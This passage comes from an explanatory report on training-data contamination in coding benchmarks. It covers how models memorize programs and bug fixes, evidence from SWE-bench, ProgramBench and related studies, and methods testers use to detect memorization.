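Here $E$ is an error that never goes away, while the second term shrinks as the model recites more of the text, and faster if $\alpha$ is larger. The chance of reciting a whole text of $T$ tokens is $e^{-(L_1 + \dots + L_T)}$. The argument about gotree in effect assumes a constant error of $E = 0.0001$.

If $E$ is clearly above zero, the argument is correct, and the chance of reciting a text intact falls exponentially with its length. If $E$ is practically zero and $\alpha$ is at most 1, the chance still falls toward zero, but more slowly. If $E$ is practically zero and $\alpha$ is above 1, the errors add up to a finite total, so the chance levels off as length grows. Schaeffer and colleagues call this last case "deterministic lock-in" and found it in models that had trained on many copies of the text.

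Their models had at most 344 million parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts), and the longest solution was under 2,000 tokens, so this doesn't prove that a model could recite a whole program from memory. Novels provide more direct evidence. Cooper and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 70B only "Mr. and Mrs. D", the start of the first *Harry Potter* book, then had it write 50 tokens at a time, feeding its output back as the prompt. The model produced a nearly exact copy of the 304-page book, with a similarity score of 0.992, where 1 is a perfect match. The researchers helped a little at the ends of chapters, where the model tended to stop, by inserting the next chapter's heading.

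Cooper and colleagues call this an extreme case, and most of the models they tested hadn't memorized most of the 200 books. But according to *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026), the same model also produced hundreds of pages of *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, almost word for word, when given just the novel's first sentence.

In both recitals, the software searched for the most likely continuation at each step. Coding agents often choose tokens with some randomness, which makes errors more likely. When Schaeffer and colleagues sampled tokens according to the models' predicted probabilities instead of always taking the most likely one, the scores of heavily contaminated models fell by a factor of up to 40. So models probably rarely recite a long program perfectly in an ordinary benchmark run.

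A model also doesn't need to recall the source verbatim, since it can get every comment and variable name wrong and still pass the hidden tests. Yang and colleagues examined 207 ProgramBench runs in which the model's program passed at least 75% of the tests. The median program had 1,173 lines, compared with 3,068 for the originals, so in most of these runs the model can't have reproduced the whole source.

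An agent can also repair mistakes in a function it remembers. A wrong token often stops the code from compiling, and the agent can then read the error message and fix it. This helps some models more than others. Claude Sonnet 4.6 modified existing files about 18 times per ProgramBench task on average, while GPT 5.4 did so about once and wrote nearly all of its code in one go.

Finally, a model can raise its score by recalling only part of a program. If it recalls each token with probability 0.9999, it reproduces a 50-line function of about 500 tokens without error 95% of the time. One such function could be enough to turn a near miss like gotree into a full pass.

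### Remembering the logic but not the text

Meeus, Ramakrishna and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Functional Memorization in Code Language Models*, studied cases in which a model reproduces the logic of its training code in different wording. To distinguish this from ordinary programming skill, they needed pairs of models that differed mainly in whether they had trained on certain code. Training such pairs from scratch would have cost too much, so they used open models with published intermediate versions. The later version, which had trained on the code, was the target model, and the earlier one was the reference model. They did this for OLMo-3 (32 billion and 7 billion parameters), StarCoder (15 billion) and CrystalCoder (7 billion).

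The test functions were 10 to 50 lines of Python, Java, C, Rust or Go. A language model removed textbook algorithms, tutorials and other generic code, and kept functions with specific logic that an owner might want to protect, such as pricing rules. About 7–10% of functions passed this filter, and most datasets contained 5,000 of them. Both models received each function's signature (its name and parameters) with up to 250 tokens of preceding code, and had to write the rest.

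Call the original function $x$, the target model's version $x_T$ and the reference model's version $x_R$. The target model has functionally memorized $x$ if three conditions hold:

- Its version behaves like the original: $\text{SIM}_{\text{func}}(x, x_T) \geq 0.8$.
- Its version shares little wording with the original: $\text{SIM}_{\text{text}}(x, x_T) < 0.75$.
- The reference model's version doesn't behave like the original: $\text{SIM}_{\text{func}}(x, x_R) < 0.8$.

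The text score is BLEU, which runs from 0 to 1 and measures how many short token sequences two texts share. For the behavior score, a coding agent devised $N = 10$ inputs for each function, ran the original and the model's version on each, and computed how often they agreed:

$$\text{SIM}_{\text{func}}(x, x^*) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}\big[\text{Exec}(x, I_k) = \text{Exec}(x^*, I_k)\big]$$

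$\text{Exec}(x, I_k)$ is everything observable when $x$ runs on input $I_k$, including its return value, errors, printed text and file changes. The term in the sum is 1 if the two functions do the same thing and 0 otherwise. A comparison counted only if the original function ran properly on at least eight inputs that together exercised at least 80% of its lines and produced at least two different results. About 90% of functions met these requirements, but only about 80% did in Rust.

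One of the functions calculated sales commissions in the Bulgarian cities of Sofia, Varna and Plovdiv. Given only the signature, which mentions a city and a sales volume, the target model wrote a function with the same three cities and the same sales thresholds. It organized the data differently, so the text score was only 0.26, but its results matched on 80% of the inputs. The reference model made up flat rates for New York, Los Angeles, Chicago and Houston, and its results matched on none of the inputs. Programming skill is unlikely to explain how the target model produced the same cities as the original.

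Across the models, 0.3% to 3.4% of the filtered functions met all three conditions. For OLMo-3 32B the rate was 1.0% to 3.4%, highest for Rust and C and about half as high for Java and Go. OLMo-3 7B, which trained on the same data, had lower rates of 0.7% to 2.8%. StarCoder and CrystalCoder had rates of 0.3% to 0.5%, perhaps partly because they are worse at writing working code.

Checks that compare text would have missed most of these cases. For OLMo-3 32B, 92.2% of the functions flagged by running them fell below the textual similarity threshold. Of the functions flagged for their text, 66.9% didn't behave like the original. In one of these, the model reproduced code for looking up book ratings on Goodreads almost word for word but replaced the secret access key with a variable, so its output didn't match the original's on any input.

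Meeus and colleagues also measured near-verbatim memorization, again counting only functions that the reference model failed to reproduce, and found rates of 0.3% to 1.0%. This exclusion lowered the estimate considerably. On one set of Python functions, OLMo-3 32B completed 1.6% almost word for word, but the reference model completed 1.2%. In Rust, the reference model reached 4.3%. Code contains a lot of boilerplate, and some of these functions had probably appeared in earlier training data.

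Functional memorization was more common for logic that appeared in many variants. For Python functions that OLMo-3 32B reproduced in behavior but not in text, the training data contained an average of 83 near-duplicates with similar meaning but different wording, compared with 14 for functions it didn't reproduce. A popular program with many ports and imitations is likely to have many such variants.

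The study's main weakness is its imperfect reference models. The target models had trained on much more than the test functions, so some may have become better at programming in general, which would make the estimates too high. But the reference models had already trained on some of the same code. For that code, the estimates include only what a model gained from training on it again, which would make them too low.

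### From single functions to whole programs

The share of jq that a model remembers could be a good deal higher than the study's rate of 3.4% per function, because famous programs exist in far more copies than the average function and leading models are probably much larger than 32 billion parameters. It could also be lower, because the models in the study saw the function's exact signature and often the code before it, which a model working on ProgramBench doesn't.

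An average can also hide extreme cases. Cooper and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 70B had memorized only about 0.6% of passages sampled from a collection of nearly 200,000 books, but almost all of *Nineteen Eighty-Four*. Memorization may well vary as much between programs, so a low average over random functions is weak evidence of how much of SQLite a model remembers.

Even a model that remembers many of a program's functions still has much of the work of rebuilding it left to do. Suppose a program has 130 functions and a model remembers the logic of 3.4% of them, which is four or five. It still has to write the other 125 or so and make them all work together. Meeus and colleagues tested each function in surroundings built for the original, so the model didn't have to get the rest of the program right. Their 80% threshold is also far more lenient than a benchmark that requires every test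 to pass.

The study is most useful as proof that a model can retain logic without retaining the text. But it can't show how much of a whole program a model remembers, or how much that memory adds to a score.

### Manuals, quirks and design

A model can remember a lot about a program besides its source code, such as the user manual. Remembering the manual saves little work on ProgramBench and MirrorCode because both give the model the documentation, except perhaps when the model remembers implementation details that ProgramBench removed.

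Undocumented quirks are more useful to remember. Bug reports, changelogs and forum answers often describe what a program does with strange input. Yang and colleagues stress that a model with a runnable copy can run the same commands as the hidden tests, so in principle it can discover all of this behavior itself. But they accept that a model may never try certain combinations of options and inputs, and they regard this as part of the challenge. A model that remembers a bug report about one of those combinations knows to try it.

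Some quirks come from the details of a program's arithmetic. One ProgramBench target, jplot, draws graphs in a terminal by assigning each point to a character cell. A version that rounds down where the original rounds to the nearest cell would draw a slightly different graph. Yang and colleagues identified five targets with this kind of risk, inspected their tests, and found none that depended on such details. So remembering exactly how the original does its arithmetic probably doesn't help much on ProgramBench.

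A model can also remember how a program is organized, as Claude did for chardet, with several mistakes. This could save much planning, but models on ProgramBench don't seem to copy the original layout. In the runs that passed at least 75% of the tests, the median solution had 3 files, compared with 15 in the original. Four models that Yang and colleagues examined more closely wrote only 10–29% as many functions as the original programmers. The models may still have remembered the main algorithm, which they could reproduce without copying the layout.

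### Remembered tests

Many public repositories contain tests as well as source code. A test often pairs an input with the correct output, so a model that remembers the tests has some of the correct answers, even if it can't reproduce any of the program's code. Tests are therefore a second source of contamination, which would remain if only the source code were excluded from the training data.

In ProgramBench, about 51,000 of the 248,853 hidden tests (20.5%) came from the repositories' own test suites, so they may have been in the training data in some form. An agent wrote the rest. The agent reused existing tests for SQLite and PHP, among others, but 59 of the 200 repositories had none to reuse.

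Remembering tests probably has a modest effect on ProgramBench scores. The model can already get the correct output for any input by running the program, so a remembered test helps only by showing it which input to try. And a model that remembers a fifth of the tests must still write a program that passes the others to get a full pass.

NL2Repo-Bench is more exposed, because it grades with the original test suites and gives the model only a written description, without a runnable copy of the program. A model that remembers these tests may know the correct output for an input that the description doesn't cover, or the function names that the tests use. MirrorCode also takes some of its tests from original suites, but it shows the model about two thirds of its tests, so memory could help only with the rest.

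E2E-SWE avoids the problem most directly by using specifications and tests written from scratch. A model that trained before those tests existed can't have memorized them. It may still benefit from remembering the program's older tests, since two people testing the same program will often check the same behavior. New tests can also introduce mistakes, but these don't seem to have distorted the scores much. In E2E-SWE's own audit, a language model flagged only 2.2% of attempts as having an outcome changed by problems with the task.

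## How much has contamination distorted other coding benchmarks?

Researchers have studied contamination longest on benchmarks that ask for much less than a whole program. In *Quantifying Contamination in Evaluating Code Generation Capabilities of Language Models*, Riddell, Ni and Cohan (2024) searched two open training datasets, the Pile and the Stack, for solutions to HumanEval and MBPP, two sets of short Python exercises. They found solutions to 12.2% of the HumanEval exercises in the Pile and 18.9% in the Stack. Models did significantly better on exercises with a similar solution in their training data.

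That result is suggestive, but exercises whose solutions appear all over the web are probably common and easy, so models might have done better on them anyway. Removing the contaminated exercises didn't change the ranking of the models. *On Leakage of Code Generation Evaluation Datasets* (2024) did find different rankings on contaminated and uncontaminated benchmarks, although two benchmarks can differ in ways other than contamination.

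Most of the later work concerns SWE-bench. Each task gives a model a real software repository and a bug report (an "issue"), and the model has to change the code to fix the bug. The fix counts only if it passes hidden tests, some of which come from the programmers' own fix. The original 2023 benchmark drew on 12 open-source Python repositories. SWE-bench Verified contains 500 of its tasks, which software engineers reviewed for clarity and fairness.

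### Models recognize the bugs

Liang, Garg and Zilouchian Moghaddam (2025), in *The SWE-Bench Illusion*, gave ten models from OpenAI and Anthropic (the developer of Claude) a job that should be hard without memory. A model saw only the issue text and the repository's name, and had to name a file that the real fix changed. The best model, OpenAI's o3, got 76% right on SWE-bench Verified. On 245 issues from popular repositories outside the benchmark, such as NumPy and PyTorch, Liang and colleagues give the highest accuracy as 53%. (Their chart shows 56% for Claude Opus 4, but the gap is large either way.)

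Issue text sometimes reveals the file. When Liang and colleagues excluded issues that contained file paths or import statements, o3 still scored 70% on SWE-bench Verified and 47% on the outside repositories.

Part of the gap could still come from the tasks themselves. Engineers chose the Verified issues partly for their clear descriptions, which should make the right file easier to guess, and a very large project like PyTorch has more files to choose from. A better comparison uses only the SWE-bench repositories and leaves out the Verified set. On a random sample of the other SWE-bench issues, o3 scored 69%. On newer issues from the same repositories, mostly from after the benchmark's cutoff date, it scored 59% according to the paper's chart, though the text gives a higher range. The chart's figure is not far above o3's 55% on outside repositories. If the chart is right, the models knew something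 about particular old issues, not just how each project arranges its files.

In the second experiment, Liang and colleagues deleted the functions that the real fix had changed and asked the model to rewrite them, given the rest of the file, the issue and the functions' names. They measured the share of five-token sequences in the model's code that also occurred in the true fixed version. Claude Opus 4 had the highest overlap on SWE-bench Verified, at 34.9%. Its overlap was 18.2% on newer issues from the same repositories, 18.1% on a benchmark of code reorganization tasks and 13.9% on outside repositories. Models again differed a lot, with o3-mini reaching only 3.6% on SWE-bench Verified.

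Liang and colleagues also checked whether each model's code was closer to the fixed function or to the original buggy one. On the newer issues, six of eight models wrote code closer to the buggy version, as one would expect if they had trained on the old code but not on the fix. The differences were only a few percentage points, so this is weak evidence by itself, but it is consistent with the other evidence.

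In a third experiment, the models received the code just before each changed snippet and had to continue from there. They reproduced at least one snippet exactly in 11.7% to 31.6% of the SWE-bench Verified tasks. This result is harder to interpret because Liang and colleagues ran the experiment only on that benchmark, and because a snippet can be so short that any programmer would write the same thing.

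OpenAI got more direct evidence by having one model question three others about the benchmark. Given only a task's ID number, Gemini 3 Flash reproduced the fix for a bug in how the web framework Django checks usernames. GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 also recalled fixes in detail. There is now little doubt that leading models had seen many of these bugs and fixes.

The effect on the models' scores is much less clear. Liang and colleagues write that scores are likely inflated, but their experiments don't test whether a model solves a task, let alone whether it would have failed without its memory. In the real benchmark, the model can search the repository, so already knowing which file to open may save it only a few commands.

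### Did recall change the scores?

OpenAI dropped SWE-bench Verified in February 2026 both because of contamination and because many of the tests were faulty. The faulty tests would be a problem even for a model that had never seen the repositories.

The best scores had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures were the models' fault. At least six engineers reviewed each of 138 tasks that o3 didn't reliably solve in 64 attempts. They found serious faults in 59.4% of these tasks. In 35.5% of the reviewed tasks, the tests required particular implementation details. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the task description didn't mention. For example, the tests for one task in pylint, a tool that checks Python code, import a function called `get_annotation`. The description never mentions that name, so a correct fix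 that uses a different name fails.

Faulty tests lower scores and contamination tends to raise them, but the two also interact. A model that has memorized the real fix may use a name that the tests require. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a new Django parameter called `edit_only`, which the description didn't explicitly specify. GPT-5.2's written reasoning mentioned the parameter and correctly dated it to around Django 4.1.

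If recall explains all 31 successes, it added 6.2 percentage points to GPT-5.2's score on the 500 tasks. This is about the best estimate of score inflation available from this evidence. It could be too high, because a strong model can sometimes guess what a hidden test requires, or too low, because recall may also have helped on tasks that had no flaws.

A newer score suggests that the effect has grown. OpenAI's audit implies that about 82 of the 500 tasks have serious faults, so a model that failed only those would score 83.6%. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, scored 93.9%, so it must have passed at least 50 or so of the tasks that OpenAI's reviewers thought extremely difficult or impossible. Some of these tasks may be less broken than the reviewers believed, and a better model is presumably better at guessing names from a project's conventions, but it would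 be surprising if recall played no part.

Anthropic screened SWE-bench Verified and two related benchmarks, SWE-bench Pro and SWE-bench Multilingual, for memorization and concluded that it doesn't explain Mythos Preview's improvement. Thequalifying checks are described in the model's system card, a long report that accompanies a new model. A Claude model compared each attempted fix with the real one and estimated the probability that the attempt came from memory. Anthropic instructed it to discount similarities that a competent programmer would produce anyway. A simpler program looked for copied comments, which are stronger evidence of memorization because comments don't affect how code runs. If either check flagged any model's attempt at a problem, Anthropic treated the problem as possibly memorized and removed it for every model.

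With a cutoff of 0.7, the screen removed 8–15% of each benchmark. Mythos Preview's lead over Claude Opus 4.6 shrank by at most 3.5 points. The original leads were 13.1 points on SWE-bench Verified, 24.4 on Pro and 9.5 on Multilingual, so most of each lead remained. Anthropic tried the full range of cutoffs and found a substantial lead at every cutoff.

Anthropic used the same approach when it released Claude Opus 4.7 later that month. According to a footnote in the announcement, the screens flagged some problems in all three benchmarks, and Opus 4.7's margin over Opus 4.6 holds without them. The footnote doesn't include the number of flagged problems or the scores without them. On SWE-bench Pro, the margin before exclusions was 10.9 points (64.3% against 53.4%), according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 makes a big leap in coding*.

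Excluding the suspect problems didn't change Anthropic's conclusion about which model is better. But that conclusion would hold even if contamination had greatly inflated the scores, provided that the models benefited about equally. Anthropic's results include a hint that they didn't. As Anthropic loosened the filter and flagged problems came back in, the older models' pass rates fell while Mythos Preview's stayed roughly level. The flagged problems were therefore harder than average for the older models but not for Mythos Preview. Anthropic acknowledges that this pattern would appear if Mythos Preview had memorized some of the harder problems.

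The 3.5 points aren't a good estimate of inflation either. A correct fix is more likely than a wrong one to resemble the real fix, so screening for resemblance will remove some genuine successes, which could narrow the lead even if no model had memorized anything. The figure could also understate inflation, because the screen relies heavily on matching text and probably misses a lot of functional memorization.

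One case in the system card shows how hard it is to judge even a single attempt. Mythos Preview worked out a solution, built it and tested it. It then seemed to recall the real fix, and its final answer contained the same helper functions as that fix. A screen would rightly flag this attempt, because the model clearly remembered something. But if the solution it had already tested was correct, recall didn't change the result.

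### How much similarity is suspicious?

Another benchmark seems to suggest the opposite. *SWE Atlas* (Raghavendra, Dan and colleagues, 2026) describes 284 new tasks that engineers wrote for the data company Scale AI, using 18 open-source repositories. In 70 of them, a model must refactor code (reorganize it without changing what it does), and in another 90 it must write tests for existing code. The reference answers to the refactoring tasks come from changes that the projects' programmers made, so models may have trained on them.

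Raghavendra and colleagues compared each successful answer with the reference answer. Their main measure was Jaccard similarity. If $A$ is the set of lines that the model added and $B$ is the set of lines that the reference answer added, then

$$J(A, B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

This is the number of lines that appear in both texts, divided by the number that appear in either. It is 1 for a perfect copy and 0 if no line matches. They also used a standard tool that scores how closely two texts match in sequence.

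| Task and model | Jaccard similarity | Sequence similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Refactoring, Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.51 | 0.68 |
| Refactoring, GPT-5.4 | 0.35 | 0.61 |
| Test writing, Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.10–0.11 | 0.16–0.18 |
| Test writing, GPT-5.4 | 0.08 | 0.14–0.16 |

If a model reproduced reference answers from memory, its scores would cluster near 1. Raghavendra and colleagues conclude that their results don't fit verbatim memorization, but add that this doesn't prove the benchmark is free of contamination.

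This is convincing for test writing. For refactoring, the similarity is higher than their description suggests. They write that successful answers share roughly a third to a half of their added lines with the reference, but those figures are Jaccard similarities, which divide the number of shared lines by the total lines in both answers, counting shared lines once. If the model's answer and the reference are the same length, the share of the model's lines that match is $2J/(1+J)$, where $J$ is the Jaccard similarity. That is about two thirds for Claude Opus 4.6 and half for GPT-5.4.

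Even a two-thirds match might not come from contamination. Refactoring often means moving existing code into a new file, and the moved lines count as added in both the model's answer and the reference answer. Most of the tasks also specify the interface that the new code must have, which determines some lines exactly. Nobody knows how much similarity to expect from a model that has never seen the reference answer.

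For that reason, the SWE Atlas figures don't really contradict *The SWE-Bench Illusion*. The 35% overlap that Liang and colleagues found isn't high in absolute terms. It is evidence of memorization only because the same model's overlap was about half as high on newer issues from the same repositories. SWE Atlas has no such comparison, though Raghavendra and colleagues could have made one by adding tasks based on changes made to the projects after the models finished training.

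### From bug fixes to whole programs

A SWE-bench answer is usually much shorter than a program rebuilt from a spec. The Django username fix that Gemini 3 Flash recited changes a few characters on each of two lines, so a model that remembers those lines has the whole answer. Remembering two lines of a whole program would rarely help as much. Verbatim recall should therefore explain a smaller share of success on rebuilding tasks than on bug fixes.

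The most famous target programs also exist in far more copies than a typical bug fix. The difference is reduced because SWE-bench draws on projects such as Django and scikit-learn, which are far better known than the typical ProgramBench target, and every later release of Django contains the fixed lines. But the connection between a particular issue and its fix is probably much rarer in training data than the fixed code is. A model that rebuilds a program only has to associate the program's name with its code, and a typical repository repeats the name in many of its files. For the most famous targets, recall could well be easier to trigger than on SWE-bench, even though there is much more to recall.

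The tests matter at least as much as the length. The clearest signs of inflated scores on SWE-bench come from tasks whose tests require something the description leaves out, because a model that doesn't remember the missing detail from training has almost no honest way to pass. ProgramBench and MirrorCode mostly avoid this problem by letting the model run the original program to see what it should do. NL2Repo-Bench doesn't allow this and reuses the original tests, so among the rebuilding benchmarks, it is the most likely to be as badly distorted by contamination as OpenAI thinks SWE-bench Verified was.

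Anthropic's method of removing suspect tasks and rescoring the rest would be harder to apply to rebuilding benchmarks. Anthropic screened three SWE-bench variants with 297 to 731 problems each and found that the results became mostly noise once fewer than about 30 problems remained. MirrorCode has only 25 target programs before any are removed.

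## Can testers tell whether a model remembers a given program?

The surest way to find out whether a model saw a program is to search its training data. *Model See Model Do* (2026) does this for a set of bugs and their fixes by checking them against The Stack v2, a public collection of source code. This works only if the developer trained on public data and says so, which leading companies mostly don't do. Even then, a match shows that the model saw the code, not that it remembers any of it. So testers usually probe the model itself.

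### Asking the model to continue the code

In a completion probe, the tester gives the model a passage of source code and asks it to continue, as in the memorization tests on novels. This only requires sending text and reading the reply, so it works on closed models. Epoch AI's memorization screen for MirrorCode also tests whether models can recite source code.

Suppose that an invented program called tidetab, which prints tide tables, contains this function:

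```python
def load_stations(json_path, region):
    with open(json_path, encoding="utf-8") as f:
        stations = json.load(f)
    # gauge 5 drifts 7 cm after dredging, see #218
    if region == "fen":
        stations = [s for s in stations if s["id"] % 37 != 5]
    return stations
```

In one probe, the tester shows the model the first two lines, and it writes the third exactly. This match is almost no evidence that the model remembers the program, because the function's name and the open file nearly determine the line. In another, the tester shows the first three lines, and the model writes the comment about gauge 5 and the rule involving 37. Nothing in those lines hints at either, so the model almost certainly remembers the code. A program that compares text would give both continuations a perfect score.

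The model might also write a loop that skips every station whose number leaves a remainder of 5 when divided by 37, without the comment and in quite different wording. It would clearly have remembered the rule, but the text comparison would probably miss it. (This is functional memorization.)

In *DevOps-Gym*, Tang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) used a completion probe to choose repositories for a benchmark of software maintenance tasks in Java and Go. They sampled 20 snippets from each repository's build files, configuration files and tests. For each snippet, they gave the model 50 tokens and compared the next 50 it generated with the original. They flagged the snippet if any of five measures crossed a threshold, such as an edit similarity above 0.7 or a shared run of more than 30 tokens. They excluded repositories in which 20% or more of the snippets were flagged.

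The two models they tested gave very different results on some repositories:

| Repository | Snippets flagged, GPT-4o | Snippets flagged, Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|
| junit-framework | 10% | 10% |
| hugo | 0% | 12.5% |
| beego | 0% | 56% |
| checkstyle | 42% | 50% |
| fastjson2 | 40% | 73% |

Tang and colleagues note that even the cleanest repositories, such as junit-framework, had about 10% of their snippets flagged. They attribute this to common patterns and standard configurations that appear throughout public code. That is probably part of the explanation, but GPT-4o had no flagged snippets in six of the 19 repositories they list. Claude Sonnet 4 may have been better at predicting conventional code, or it may have remembered some of these files, and the probe can't distinguish between these explanations.

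Claude Sonnet 4 reached the 20% cutoff in 15 of the 19 repositories and GPT-4o in only four, so testers can learn little about what one model remembers by screening another. The samples are also small. With 20 snippets, a repository whose true rate is 10% will still reach the cutoff about 13% of the time, and one whose true rate is 30% will fall below it about 11% of the time.

### How much would the model get right anyway?

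A model can sometimes complete a text word for word without having trained on it (*Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, 2025). In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) argue that completion tests can still provide good evidence of memorization if testers also run them on similar text that the model can't have seen. They tried this with Wikipedia passages and OLMo 2 32B, whose training data is public. The model reproduced the next 10 tokens exactly for 7.54% of the passages it had trained on and 1.84% of those it hadn't, so about 24% of the apparent recall was probably good prediction.

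The same comparison can test a single passage. The tester runs the probe on $N$ unseen control passages and scores each by how likely the model is to produce the original continuation. For a suspect passage $s$, the tester then computes

$$\hat p(s) = \frac{1 + \#\{\text{controls that score at least as high as } s\}}{N+1}$$

If $s$ scores higher than all 99 controls, $\hat p$ is 0.01. A model that had never seen $s$ would produce a result that extreme at most 1% of the time, provided the controls are unseen and resemble $s$ in everything else that affects the score. In the tidetab example, the controls could be functions from similar tools written after the model was trained. Many of them would also have an easily predicted line after opening a file, so the first match wouldn't stand out, but the match on the rule involving 37 would.

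Good controls are hard to find for a famous old program. New code by other people may differ in style, and new versions of the same program tend to reuse old code.

Cuadron and Gupta (2026), in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, ran a controlled probe on much newer models. Their benchmark asks agents to make series of changes to 140 open-source Python projects. In the probe, a model saw the first 40% of a block of code from the original programmers' changes and had to write the rest. They counted a continuation as nearly verbatim if it was at least 90% similar to the original.

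Claude Opus 5.5 reproduced 19.2% of the blocks, Claude Fable 5 reproduced 15.1% and Claude Opus 4.8 reproduced 4.9%. The GPT, GLM and Kimi models each reproduced less than 2%, about the same as for code written after their training data ended. It is fairly clear that some Claude models remember parts of these repositories and that the other models reproduce much less, at least in response to this prompt.

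Cuadron and Gupta also tested other old code from the same repositories. Opus 5.5 reproduced 13.8% of it, and the average within-repository difference between the benchmark code and this other code was 4 points, with a 95% interval from −1.7 to 10.2. They conclude that no model showed recall specific to the benchmark. That comparison suits a benchmark of individual changes, but it would be wrong for a clone-from-spec benchmark, in which the whole repository is the answer, because a model that remembered all of jq equally well would show no difference between its parts. Code written after the model's training is a more useful control for that kind of benchmark.

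### Using probabilities instead of text

Membership inference tries to determine whether a particular text was in a model's training data. In the basic version, which *Analyzing Code Provenance in LLMs for Programming Education* (2026) sets out, the tester feeds the code to the model and reads off the probability it gives to each token. Code from the training data should get higher probabilities on average. The usual score for a text $x$ of $N$ tokens is

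$$s(x) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log p(x_i \mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})$$

and the tester classifies the text as seen if the score exceeds some threshold. The model doesn't have to write anything, so it can't refuse.

A simple function can get a high score just because it is simple. *Are AI Coders Snitches?* (Li, Wei and colleagues, 2025) explains several corrections using the one-line function `def add(a, b): return a + b`. One method divides the score by the length of the compressed code, to allow for its complexity. Another, Min-K%, averages only the least likely tokens, such as the name `add`. A third subtracts the score from a smaller model, and a fourth compares the function with slightly altered versions, such as one that returns `a - b`.

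Source code is especially hard for these methods because grammar determines many of its tokens. In a Python loop, `in` is very likely to follow `for` and a variable name whether or not the model has seen the file. Most of the useful information is in the names and other free choices, but a plain average gives them no extra weight. Li and colleagues also found that changes to the code, such as different names or statements, make detection less reliable. A test on one version of a program may therefore fail to detect that the model trained on a modified fork.

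*Detecting Data Contamination in LLMs via In-Context Learning* describes CoDeC, which tests a whole dataset instead of a single text. Zawalski, Boubdir and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Data Contamination in LLMs via In-Context Learning*, start from the observation that examples from an unfamiliar dataset usually help a model predict more of it. If the model has already learned the dataset, extra examples add little and may interfere with what it memorized. CoDeC works as follows:

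1. Measure the average log-probability of the tokens in a sample $x$.
2. Put one or more other samples from the same dataset in front of $x$ and measure it again.
3. Subtract the first result from the second to get $\Delta(x)$.
4. Repeat this for every sample and report the share for which $\Delta(x)$ is negative.

Zawalski and colleagues tested CoDeC on models with known training data. A dataset that a model had trained on scored higher than one it hadn't in 99.9% of comparisons, compared with 75.7% for the plain probability score, 78.5% for Min-K% and 89.6% for the compression method. They treat a CoDeC score above 80% as a warning sign of contamination. Most unseen datasets score below 20%, but some reach 60%, so they recommend comparing several models on the same dataset.

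CoDeC is impressive at telling datasets apart, but it seems to measure familiarity with a kind of text more than memory of particular passages. When Zawalski and colleagues tracked OLMo 7B during training, its scores had nearly settled after about 2% of the training steps, when it presumably hadn't yet read most of the text. Training a model on some questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, also raised its score on MMLU questions it hadn't seen. A tester could treat jq's functions as a dataset, but a high score might mean only that the model knows a lot of similar C code. A low score would also be weak evidence that the model doesn't remember jq, because the largest models tended to get very low CoDeC scores even though larger models generally recite more of their training data.

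All these methods also need token probabilities, which companies often withhold for closed models. Those companies could run the tests themselves, but outsiders usually can't run them on the models with the highest benchmark scores.

Later training can also hide evidence of contamination. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* describes models deliberately trained on half of a benchmark's questions and a stronger model's answers to them. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful answers, then hid this contamination from the ten detection methods tested. Leading models go through a lot of reinforcement learning, so methods that work on a freshly pretrained model may well fail on the version people use.

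### Altering the task

Another approach is to make a small change to the input and check whether performance drops. A person who understands a bug can still fix it after the variables are renamed, but a model that remembers the fix might need the original names to recall it.

In *Learned or Memorized?*, Djiré, Barr and colleagues (2026) tested eight open code models, with 7 to 33 billion parameters, on 19 benchmarks. They compared each model's performance on the original inputs, which the model had probably seen, with its performance on altered versions, which it probably hadn't. For tasks that start from a written description, they had another language model paraphrase the description. For tasks that start from code, they replaced more and more of the variable names with random ones. They asked for several answers at each level of alteration and averaged the results.

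If $m_k$ is the model's average performance at level $k$, its sensitivity is the largest drop from one level to the next:

$$\text{sensitivity} = \max_k\,(m_k - m_{k+1})$$

A sudden drop suggests memorization, while a model that has learned the general skill should get worse only gradually.

| Task | Typical sensitivity |
|---|---|
| Summarizing code | Below 0.3 |
| Writing code from a description | Mostly below 0.4, but about 0.8 for StarCoder on the APPS benchmark |
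| Writing tests | 0.4–0.7 |
| Fixing bugs | 0.2–0.4 on Defects4J, 0.5–0.8 on the other benchmarks |
| Finding security flaws | Below 0.1 on CVEFixes, 0.4–0.8 on the other benchmarks |

Many researchers suspect that models have trained on Defects4J, a collection of real Java bugs, and CVEFixes, a collection of security fixes, so the low scores on both surprised Djiré and colleagues. They suggest that models may have learned general lessons from this data instead of memorizing it.

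But they also give two reasons to doubt this interpretation. A model can be sensitive because it barely understands a task, so the high scores for writing tests may reflect difficulty rather than memory. And if a model has seen many slightly different copies of the same code, it may recall the answer even from an altered version, which would produce a low score. The second problem is especially serious for famous target programs because they have many forks and ports.

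De Koning, Asgari and colleagues (2026), in *A Metamorphic Testing Approach to Diagnosing Memorization in LLM-Based Program Repair*, got less reassuring results on Defects4J. When they replaced names with sensible synonyms and restructured the code without changing what it did, all seven models they tested fixed fewer of the bugs. GPT-4o's average success rate fell from 65.9% to 61.9%, and Llama 3.1 8B's fell from 35.1% to 19.1%. On GitBug-Java, a newer set of bugs, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet did about as well on the altered code as on the original.

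This pattern fits memorization, but the evidence is modest. De Koning and colleagues counted only bugs that a model had fixed at least once in their original form. This selects for lucky successes, so the fix rate would tend to fall on a second try even if the code stayed the same. The comparison with GitBug-Java relies on 37 bugs for Claude and 17 for GPT-4o. Those bugs date from around the end of the models' training data, so the models may have seen some of them.

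The four open models, for which De Koning and colleagues could obtain token probabilities, provide better evidence. These models' success rates fell most on bugs from the files they predicted best. Among the more predictable half of the bugs, the correlations ranged from 0.17 to 0.40, although the largest wasn't statistically significant. The two studies also conflict less than their conclusions suggest, because Djiré and colleagues found only that sensitivity on Defects4J was low compared with other benchmarks.

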